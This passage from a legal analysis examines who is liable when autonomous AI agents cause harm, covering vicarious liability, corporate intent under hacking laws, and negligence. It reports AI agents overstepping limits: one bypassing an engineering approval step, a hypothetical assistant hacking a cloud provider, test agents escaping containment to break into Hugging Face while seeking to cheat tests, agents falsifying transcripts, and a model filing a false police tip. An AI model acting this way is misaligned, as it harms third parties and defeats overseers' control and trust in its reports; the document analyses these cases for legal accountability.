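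The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, even though it had no evidence of how the airline built or tested the chatbot. If other courts infer carelessness as readily, businesses will seldom escape liability for what their chatbots tell customers. But the ruling has little weight as a precedent, because it was a small claim in which the employee representing the airline did not explain its main argument.

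### Damage to strangers

None of this helps the small firm much. UETA covers only transactions between people or organisations, and wiping a stranger's database is not a transaction. The firm also did not rely on anything the bot told it.

UETA's comments state generally that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results. This works for contracts but is too broad for accidents. If a gardener's well-maintained chainsaw breaks and injures a passer-by, the gardener is usually not liable unless they were careless. Treating the bot as a tool stops the hobbyist from blaming the bot, but the firm still has to prove a claim against the hobbyist.

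Employer's liability would be more useful to the firm because it applies even if the employer was not careless. Under the Restatement, an employee is a legal agent whose principal has the right to control how the work is done, and even an unpaid helper can qualify. But a customer usually does not have to pay if an independent contractor, such as a plumber who chooses the tools and methods, carelessly floods the neighbour's flat.

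The employee must also have been acting within the scope of employment, which covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It does not cover an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer. An act can be within the scope even if the employer forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway, and the company had to pay because he was doing its business at the time.

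### The case for treating software like staff

Suppose a company replaces a clerk with a program. If the clerk had carelessly wiped a stranger's records, the company would have been liable, no matter how well it had trained the clerk. If the program wipes them, the stranger has to prove that the company itself was careless. Automating the job has reduced the company's liability, although the stranger's loss is the same.

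Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets principals act through others while ensuring that they bear the consequences of their choices. The theory concerns legal agents, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that chooses software over staff.

In variant B of the invented case, human review would still leave a 0.5% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss, or $2,000 a year on average. If review is all that reasonable care requires, a negligence rule leaves that cost with the victims. A rule modelled on employer's liability could move it to the company.

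Mihailis Diamantis proposes in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a corporation should be treated as "employing" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and gains substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for any harm the algorithm caused, as if a human employee had caused it. Anat Lior argues more broadly in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) for strict liability for AI accidents, based on the relationship between a principal and a legal agent. Lior considers this a better analogy than treating AI systems as products or animals.

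The difficulty with treating a program as an agent or employee is that it commits no legal wrong for which someone else could be held liable. For this reason, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI.

Being unable to sue the program does not by itself stop a victim from suing whoever is treated as its employer. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a husband's careless driving at work injured his wife. The law at the time did not let her sue him, but New York's highest court let her sue his employer. However, the husband had done something wrong, which a program cannot do.

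Diamantis avoids this problem by asking courts to treat the program as if it were human. That works well enough for the database, since a programmer who overwrote a stranger's records with untested code would be careless. The comparison is harder to make when no human could do the job, such as making thousands of trades a second, and harder still when the claim requires an intention to deceive.

A program's scope of employment is also unclear. A program has no personal business, so it cannot leave its work to go on a "frolic" in the usual legal sense. If everything it does counts as work, its operator's liability is almost unlimited. If only permitted acts count, the operator is no longer liable once the program departs from its instructions, which may be when the victim most needs someone to be liable.

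A better test might be whether the harm was a typical risk of the job. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves and damaged a dry dock. A federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by crew members going to and from the ship was a characteristic risk of its operations. Under this test, lost data would be a typical risk of a bot that can write to databases, but a defamatory article probably would not.

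Employers have the right to direct how their staff work, but people use software agents partly to avoid giving such direction. An operator who sets a goal and leaves the rest to the program looks more like a customer hiring an independent plumber than like an employer. A strict reading of the employment analogy would therefore reduce the operator's liability as the program became more autonomous, which is the opposite of what the analogy's supporters want.

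The program may also have several possible employers, or none. The operator chooses the task, but the company that built the model has more influence over how the program does it, and both may profit. In variant C, fifty volunteers supply machines and perhaps nobody assigns the work.

The analogy is most convincing when a company gives a program a job that its employees used to do. In other cases, it amounts to strict liability, and its supporters would do better to argue for strict liability directly.

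### When the program departs from its instructions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a working group on these questions with more than 20 members, including some from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The group's discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (IMDA, May 2026), deals mainly with Singapore's private law.

According to the paper, when a software agent follows its instructions, courts can "look through" it to the person who gave them and treat the act as carrying out that person's intention. When the agent departs from its instructions, there may be no human intention behind the act. The group also doubted that *Quoine* would help with non-deterministic programs, since they may do things no programmer considered.

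The group only briefly considered whether a business that deploys a software agent might have authorised its acts under agency law, then moved on to contract and tort. The paper does not list vicarious liability among the doctrines the group discussed.

One member described a case at a real company where a software agent fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, before the change could go live. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the change. A human employee who did this would be disobeying instructions, and the employer would have to pay if the employee's carelessness harmed someone. Because the agent is a program, the victim would probably have to prove that someone at the company should have made the approval step harder to bypass.

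In the paper's main hypothetical, a consumer called Alice uses a personal assistant program supplied by Company Y. Whenever Alice gives it a new task, she tells it to ask permission before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One night she asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The file with her details is unavailable because the cloud provider that stores it is doing maintenance.

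The program hacks into the provider's servers. The hack causes more downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. In its recorded reasoning, the program had treated the hack as something to ask Alice about, but it went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group analysed this mainly as a negligence case and could not find a clear defendant. Alice had taken precautions, and Company Y and the model's developer might have done so too. Some members thought that an unexpected method should not excuse a defendant if the type of harm was foreseeable. But a booking assistant turning to hacking is arguably so extreme that the harm was not foreseeable either. Others replied that everyone knows these programs are unpredictable, so those who build and use them accept the risk. The group also disagreed about strict liability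 and left open who should pay when everyone has been careful.

The employer analogy would identify who is liable here, but not necessarily the right party. If the program is Alice's employee, she might have to pay for a hack she tried to prevent, because the program was still working to get her into the class. If it is Company Y's employee and Alice is only a customer, Company Y pays. The second view seems fairer, since Company Y sells the program and can improve it. Company Y's terms of use make users responsible for the program's actions, but those terms do not bind the cloud provider or the people whose files leaked.

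### The hobbyist, the voters and the company

The hobbyist in the invented case is not the bot's principal, because the bot cannot be a legal agent. Lior's proposal might change the result, but Diamantis's would not, since it covers corporations and the hobbyist seems to gain little from the bot. Under existing law, the firm will almost certainly have to show that the hobbyist was careless.

The voters cannot be the bot's principals either, but they might be liable for the hobbyist's carelessness if the hobbyist was running the server as their legal agent. This looks unlikely, because the hobbyist never promised to obey the voters and could switch off the server without asking them. Each voter had a say over proposed changes but no right to direct the hobbyist, and was in that respect like the sponsor in *Batzel*. The answer might be different if written rules required the hobbyist to carry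 out every vote and allowed the voters to appoint someone else.

The voters are probably not the hobbyist's legal agents either. The hobbyist invited them to make decisions about the bot, but had no right to tell them how to vote, and they probably voted for their own reasons.

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent even though the software cannot. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which IMDA cites, a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers use to screen candidates. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a claim under anti-discrimination law to continue on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, without yet deciding whether it had discriminated against anyone. In the invented case, the firm's lawyer should therefore ask whether the operator had hired another business to run the bot.

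Variant B gives the firm a better claim, which needs no new law. If an engineer at the company carelessly gave the bot access to live databases, or let it merge untested changes, the company is liable for the engineer's carelessness. The firm need not prove that the managers did anything wrong, and it may not need to identify the engineer if it can show that someone on the staff must have been careless. But if everyone on the staff took reasonable care, the company owes nothing under this rule, even though it would have had to pay if a human employee had carelessly made the same change as the bot.

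## Whose intent counts when a company's software does what would be a crime

In variant B of the invented case, where a company operates the bot, the small firm might also go to the police. Destroying someone else's data without permission is often a crime, and an American court can order a company convicted of it to compensate the victim. But a company's guilty mind has to come from a person, and the bot's act may have surprised everyone there.

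### How a company acquires a guilty mind

American federal law readily treats an employee's intent as the company's. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad's assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for a sugar shipper. The railroad argued that convicting it would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that a company that profits from its employees' dealings, and can act only through them, must answer for their intentions when they act within the scope of their jobs. Later courts usually also require that the employee meant to benefit the company, at least in part. The employee can be junior, and the company has no defence in having forbidden the act, as in civil claims against employers.

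Sometimes no single employee knew enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time using several smaller cheques, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. An appeals court approved the instruction.

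Other courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge in this way, because a company can then be found to have a guilty mind that no individual had. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court rejected an instruction that let jurors find knowing fraud by combining facts known to different employees. Even in *Bank of New England*, where pooled knowledge was allowed, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and the court looked for wilfulness in the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

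English law has traditionally been much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket charged a customer more for washing powder than its poster advertised, because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was not part of Tesco's "directing mind and will", so his failure was not Tesco's. This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, since their directors rarely deal with details.

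Parliament relaxed the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a senior manager acting within their actual or apparent authority commits a listed economic crime, the company commits it too. The list includes fraud, bribery and money laundering, but not hacking. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, extends the relaxed rule to all offences, but only for conduct after the extension takes effect.

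All these rules attribute a person's guilty mind to a company, so they have no effect when no person had one. The American rule requires an employee to have committed the crime. Pooling combines several people's knowledge, but it cannot create a purpose that none of them had. A program that ran an entire department would not be a senior manager under the 2023 Act, because the Act defines a senior manager as an individual. The same Act makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud, even if their directors knew nothing about it, but only if somebody associated with the organisation committed the fraud.

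### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest real example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and had tried to keep the tests off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently while looking for ways to cheat on the tests. OpenAI described what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

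METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 software agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. These agents included the 700 or so that carried out the attack.

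These figures have limits. The investigators had so much material that they analysed much of it with AI tools that were often unreliable, and they did not check OpenAI's own report. They also found that software agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a court would have to be careful about treating a transcript as a true record of what a program did.

For a criminal case, what OpenAI's employees knew matters more than the number of programs. In late May, one internal team saw a software agent using a message board and found instances of internet access that the company had not allowed. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of this. The company made repairs and restarted the tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious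 activity on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Why intent is the obstacle

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would be committing a crime under it. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking a website is a crime only if done knowingly.

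The CFAA contains several offences, with different mental requirements:

- Obtaining information from a computer requires intentional access without authorisation.
- Sending harmful code requires knowingly sending it and intentionally causing damage.
- Recklessly causing damage also counts, but only if it results from intentional access without authorisation.

OpenAI's staff meant their software to attack test targets that OpenAI had set up and was entitled to attack. There is no public evidence that any of the staff meant it to enter Hugging Face.

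*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be reckless if it switches off safeguards, gives a capable model the task of exploiting software and leaves it some connection to the outside world. Doing so would create a serious risk, but recklessness in this offence concerns the damage, and the prosecution must still prove that someone intended the access. It is therefore not clear that a company that was reckless about both the access and the damage has committed the offence.

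The two cases they rely on do not fill that gap, because in both a person intended the access, whereas in OpenAI's case the access itself was unexpected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused more damage than he expected. He had designed the program to get into computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car company sent out a software update that caused unintended damage, but a person had chosen to access the cars.

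A prosecutor could try to pool the knowledge of OpenAI's staff. One team had seen a program reach the internet in May, and other people knew that tests with reduced safeguards would resume in July, so the company arguably knew that its software might get out again. That knowledge would be useful evidence of recklessness, but it would not by itself prove that the company intended the software to get out.

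One software agent produced reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. The same words in an employee's email would be very damaging evidence. But the law does not count a program's text as anyone's knowledge, and the text would show what a person at OpenAI knew only if that person had read it in time to stop the attack.

The prosecution would do no better under English law. For the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers reckless damage, but the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised.

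Civil claims under the CFAA have the same difficulty. Victims can sue for damage or loss only if someone has violated the Act, so they must usually prove the same intent, though to the lower civil standard of proof. The Act also doesn't allow claims under it for negligent software design, so a victim who thinks a company built or tested its software carelessly would do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

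A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is testing a different law, California's computer-access statute, under which it sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants a court order, rather than damages, forbidding OpenAI and its software agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. California's statute also requires knowledge, but the group's case is slightly easier to argue because the statute covers a person who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed as well as a person who accesses it directly.

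Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but it cannot remove the need to prove intent. Cohen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they suggest that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

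They advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risk assessment and who approved it. The record could help a company show that it took the risk seriously. A prosecutor could also use it to show which manager knew what, so the advice works best for companies whose decisions were sensible.

### What changes when people find out

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI developer, to review its own tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. Its staff seem to have had even less intention of reaching outside systems than OpenAI's, since they thought it was impossible.

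A second disclosure followed in October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

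Pennsylvania makes it a crime to offer the police information about an offence while knowing one has none. A person who submitted the same tip could have been charged. Here, no person knew the tip existed, let alone that it was false, so no one had committed this offence.

The police objected mainly to the timing. Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and the White House's AI task force also warned about late notice. For some of that delay, nobody at Anthropic knew what had happened. Any delay after someone knew is legally different, because people who know about an incident can choose whether to report it.

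Failing to report is not always an offence. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Ruben Gallego raised the lack of any duty to report rogue models. California has required large AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026, but a false tip that injured nobody would be unlikely to qualify. But the law can punish a company for lying to investigators or destroying evidence, even if the original act was no crime.

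Knowing about one incident can also affect whether a company is found to have intended the next. English juries may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain to follow and the defendant knew that. American law often treats that awareness as knowledge. A company whose software breaks into a stranger's system once can plausibly call it an accident. That explanation is much harder to believe if the company changes nothing and the software does it five more times.

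### What Ohm and Ferguson proposed

At the Senate hearing, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm explained that hacking law depends on a standard of intent written for human perpetrators, though he did not regard software agents as independent of their creators. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm described the Hugging Face attack as a concrete example of gaps that many people had expected.

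Ohm mostly proposed civil remedies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm saw a place for criminal law but also pointed to state tort law, which covers negligence, and to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Judges have adapted tort law to new technology for centuries. Ohm also proposed letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA when a software agent carries out a cyberattack. Since the CFAA already allows some private claims, this would add little unless Congress also relaxed the intent requirement for those claims. For serious physical injury or death, Ohm recommended strict liability.

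FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was less worried about legal gaps. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to language that makes software agents sound human, which he saw as an attempt to protect companies from liability. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the clearest message on the subject from any administration official.

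The comparison applies to a company that blames its software for following instructions. It doesn't quite fit Hugging Face, where the software did something nobody had told it to do. But the FTC doesn't need the comparison, because it does not have to prove intent. A business practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Testing dangerous software with poor containment might meet that description.

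Ferguson has not always favoured using this power against AI companies. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers, not Rytr, would have posted the fake reviews, while OpenAI and Anthropic were running the software themselves.

Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, covering their safety controls and incidents in which software agents left their test environments. The investigation may lead to new obligations for the companies, but probably not much money for victims. Private parties cannot sue under the FTC Act, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed the FTC's main method of recovering victims' losses.

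### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking statute itself. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers of software agents liable for hacking, in both criminal and civil cases. The fullest account of its tests comes from a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

| | What would make them liable |
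|---|---|
| Operator | Knowing that the software agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking |
| Developer | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, when the developer knew or should have known that the software agent was capable of it |

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against either, including for attempts and conspiracies.

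The operator test is odd as reported, because recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and a program has no legal state of mind. Roll Call reports more simply that users would be liable for reckless deployment and AI companies for reckless design. That makes better sense for operators, but it conflicts with the "should have known" standard for developers, which describes negligence, because recklessness requires that the developer actually knew of the risk. Which version is in the text matters a good deal, since Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

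Either version would make the Hugging Face case easier to bring, because nobody would have to find an employee who intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The argument would be about whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable or its design reckless. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they might be able to.

As models improve, though, the capability part of the developer test will exclude fewer of them, because a model that is good at writing software is usually good at finding flaws in it. Nearly every developer would then have to defend its safeguards, including developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and it is unclear how far the original developer would have to anticipate this.

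Prison for carelessness would be unusual, though some crimes in American law require no intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had the authority to keep rats out of a food warehouse and failed to do so. His fine was $250, and convicting someone without proof of intent is easier to justify when the penalty is that small.

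The political objections are broader. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China, and Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind. Ferguson argued that it was too early for new laws because regulators had not yet shown the existing ones to be inadequate. Hawley's answer, which Liu quotes, was "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but the bill as reported would not impose it, since a developer with reasonable safeguards could cause harm without being liable.

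The bill remains a proposal, and early reports differed on whether the senators had introduced it. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, said that they had announced the legislation. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote the same day that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they still planned to do so.

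### Directors' duties

Even if the company has committed no crime, its directors may have breached their own duties. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks. They also must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In England, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence.

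An AI company's board should therefore want to know what happens after a team sees a program evade its restrictions, as a team at OpenAI did in May. But Delaware courts require bad faith to hold directors liable, and a reporting system that worked poorly once does not prove it. Directors owe these duties to the company, not outsiders. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to it, so the owner of a wiped database gets nothing from such a claim.

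### The company in the invented case

In variant B, the company has probably committed no crime under the CFAA, because nobody there meant the bot to enter or overwrite the database. The bot did damage the firm's data, and the $400,000 loss is far above the $5,000 that most civil claims under the Act require. If the firm had given the company a password for an earlier job and never cancelled it, the company might also argue that the access was authorised.

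Combining what different employees knew would not establish intent. Suppose one engineer knew that the bot could read a file containing the password, and another knew that nobody tested its merges. Together they knew enough to see the danger, which would help prove the firm negligent, but neither of them intended the bot to use the password.

The result could change if an engineer had noticed the bot logging in to the firm's database a week before the loss and had left it running because it seemed to be doing something useful. An American jury might find that the engineer intended the access from then on. The company could then be guilty too, even if its managers knew nothing. In England, an ordinary engineer's knowledge would not be enough. Someone like the head of engineering would have to have known, and the senior manager rule would have to cover hacking on the date of the offence.

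The Hawley–Murphy bill might not reach the company either. As an operator, it would be liable only if it knew what the bot was going to do, and it didn't. It would be easier to pursue as a developer if its own staff had written the program around the AI model, because they should have realised that a bot with access to passwords and untested code could break into something. If the company had downloaded the bot, the developer test would apply to the volunteers who wrote it and to the model's developer. They might have to defend their safeguards in court, while the company that ran the bot and chose not to pay for human review would not.

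## Negligence and the care owed by people who set the agent running

A negligence claim doesn't require a guilty mind. The small firm in the invented case can accept that nobody meant to wipe its database and still win against the hobbyist, if it proves five things:

- The hobbyist owed the firm a duty of care.
- The hobbyist breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would.
- Reasonable care would have prevented the loss.
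- A loss of that kind was foreseeable.
- The law gives damages for that type of loss.

Lawfare notes that American states word and apply these elements differently, but everywhere the victim has to prove them.

For England, the fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statement of July 2026. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls "deceptively simple". The definition doesn't depend on how a program works, so it should not go out of date quickly. But it doesn't distinguish a program that suggests a driving route from one that rewrites its own code, and the degree of autonomy matters when a court asks what the people involved should have foreseen.

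### Duty, and the kind of loss it covers

An operator whose program could injure people or damage their property usually owes them reasonable care. In its analysis of an AI bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that using a software agent does not raise the standard of diligence.

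The firm has difficulty claiming because it lost data, and negligence law protects bodies and physical property much more readily than money. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let those businesses claim, because they had lost only income. In England, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's draft said that a claim for purely economic harm needs a "special relationship" between the parties. A hobbyist and a firm that have never dealt with each other don't have one.

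The firm's lawyer would therefore argue that overwriting a database damages property, because it physically changes the disk. Courts have disagreed on this. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), English judges upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage to disks whose files he had altered. In American insurance cases, a federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that physical damage could include lost data, but an appeals court held in 2003 that data was not tangible property. If the firm loses this argument, its negligence claim may fail because of the kind of loss it suffered, regardless of how careless the hobbyist was or how autonomously the bot acted.

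Developers are further from the damage, so their duty is less certain. The Taskforce thought that the developer of a narrow tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors doctors would struggle to spot. It thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely to owe a duty if customers used the model in an unforeseeable way.

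A developer that sends out safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. The Taskforce relied on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that people who maintained open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to its users, partly because they actively fixed its bugs. The same reasoning might apply to the volunteers who wrote the invented bot if they still send fixes to everyone running a copy. A&O Shearman points out that the rule seems to penalise developers for helping, but that withholding a fix also makes a claim more likely.

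Some organisations owe more than reasonable care. The Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for a program, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's final statement added "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital would probably have to pay for harm from a faulty AI tool even if it had chosen the tool carefully. It could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain. These duties are rare and depend on an existing relationship, so they don't help a stranger whose database a bot has wiped.

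### Breach and the Hand formula

A reasonable person doesn't take every possible precaution. The best-known test of which ones to take comes from a case about an unattended barge. The *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank, while the attendant who might have saved it had been ashore for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether

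B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury and L is the size of the loss. Hand accepted that the attendant must sometimes go ashore, but held that someone should have been aboard during working hours in such a busy wartime harbour.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. In the invented case, the expected loss without human review is 2% of $400,000, or $8,000 a year. With review it is 0.5%, or $2,000. Review would have reduced the expected loss by $6,000 a year at a cost of $5,000, so leaving it out was careless.

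Omitting review was only narrowly unreasonable. It would have been reasonable if the loss had been less than about $333,000, or if review had cut the yearly chance of the loss by less than 1.25 percentage points. But the calculation includes only this firm's loss. A bot that can overwrite one stranger's database can probably damage other people's, and a court should count the benefit of review to all of them.

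Judges and juries seldom do this calculation because they seldom have the figures. English courts weigh the same factors without a formula. P is especially hard to estimate for a program that rewrites itself, since each merge produces a slightly different program. If the hobbyist cited 300 merges without a disaster, that would be weak evidence of safety. Even if every merge carried a 1% chance of disaster, about one in 20 runs of 300 merges would have none.

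The firm can choose which omitted precaution to base its claim on, and it should choose the one that would have cost the least. If giving the bot a read-only password would have cost nothing and cut the yearly chance of the loss from 2% to 0.4%, the hobbyist was careless not to do it. With that password in place, human review would have been unnecessary, because it could have prevented at most another $1,600 a year of expected loss.

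AI may also lower the cost of care. In late 2026, the hobbyist could have had a second AI model test each merge, probably for much less than $5,000 a year. The Taskforce warned that professionals may be negligent for failing to use AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of an auditor who doesn't use AI to search for fraud in more transactions than people could check. Similar reasoning could apply to an operator whose bot merges changes faster than anyone can read them.

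Inexperience is a weak defence. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and a court might treat a hobbyist with access to other people's systems the same way. Herbosch adds that operators who know more about a risk should take more care. After merges had broken ChaosBot nine times, for example, its founders could hardly deny knowing that voters approved faulty code.

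### Whether care would have prevented the loss

The firm must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented the loss. In the invented case, review cut the chance of such a loss from 2% to 0.5%, so it would have prevented three out of four. Without better evidence, there is therefore a 75% chance that review would have prevented this one, which is enough for the firm to succeed on this point.

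Suppose instead that review had cost only $1,000 and cut the chance from 2% to 1.2%. It would have saved $3,200 a year, so leaving it out would have been plainly careless. Oddly, the firm would probably still get nothing, because review would have prevented only 40% of losses. In some medical cases, courts avoid this result by compensating the patient for a lost chance, which here would mean 40% of $400,000, or $160,000. Herbosch suggests extending that approach to AI, but courts have mostly kept it to medicine.

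The firm may be able to get stronger evidence than statistics. The bot's version history shows which change did the damage, so an expert could run that change on a copy of the database. If the change overwrites the copy every time, anyone who had tested it would have noticed. The Taskforce expected experiments like this to help claimants. They help less if the program behaves differently on each run, or if the supplier has since withdrawn the model.

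Missing records usually make a claim harder to prove, but English courts can draw inferences against a defendant who should have kept them. The European Commission proposed going further and shifting the burden of proof in some AI cases. Vos (2026), the senior civil judge in England and Wales and chair of the Taskforce, notes in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that the Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025.

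When several people were careless, each may say that the harm would have happened without them. The Taskforce answers this with the principle of "material contribution". Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give its example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, which carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river. Neither discharge alone would have raised the pollution to a harmful level, but both plants can be liable. The principle seems promising for a claim against the voters in the invented case, since no single vote was necessary or sufficient to pass the fatal change. But the firm would first have to prove that each voter owed it a duty of care and voted carelessly.

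English judges relaxed the rules further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), for workers who had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove scientifically whose asbestos was responsible, so the judges held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so the firm probably couldn't use it. Law Gazette reported that even the Taskforce saw possible "liability gaps" where claimants must prove causation for autonomous decisions.

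### The program's own choice

The hobbyist may argue that the bot chose to overwrite the database. When a person freely decides to do harm, that decision can break the chain of causation between an earlier act and the damage. This is why a knife manufacturer is not usually liable for a stabbing. The Taskforce used this comparison for people who misuse AI, and thought developers would seldom be liable for the misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have stopped it.

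A program's choice differs from a person's because there is no other person to blame for it. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer (the Taskforce's word for an operator) is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

A careless person can be liable even when the harm also depended on someone else's choice. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise escaped at night while the officers in charge of them slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the yacht's owner, because the officers should have been guarding against exactly this. The same reasoning would apply if the hobbyist blamed the voters, because human review would have reduced the risk of strangers approving code they hadn't tested.

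The firm doesn't have to show that anyone could have foreseen this particular change. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded, which nobody could have expected. The boy still won, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. Herbosch applies the same rule to AI and concludes that the category of harm current systems cause is generally foreseeable.

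The outcome then depends on how broadly a court describes the category. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the worker lost because the court treated the eruption, caused by a chemical reaction nobody knew about, as a different kind of accident.

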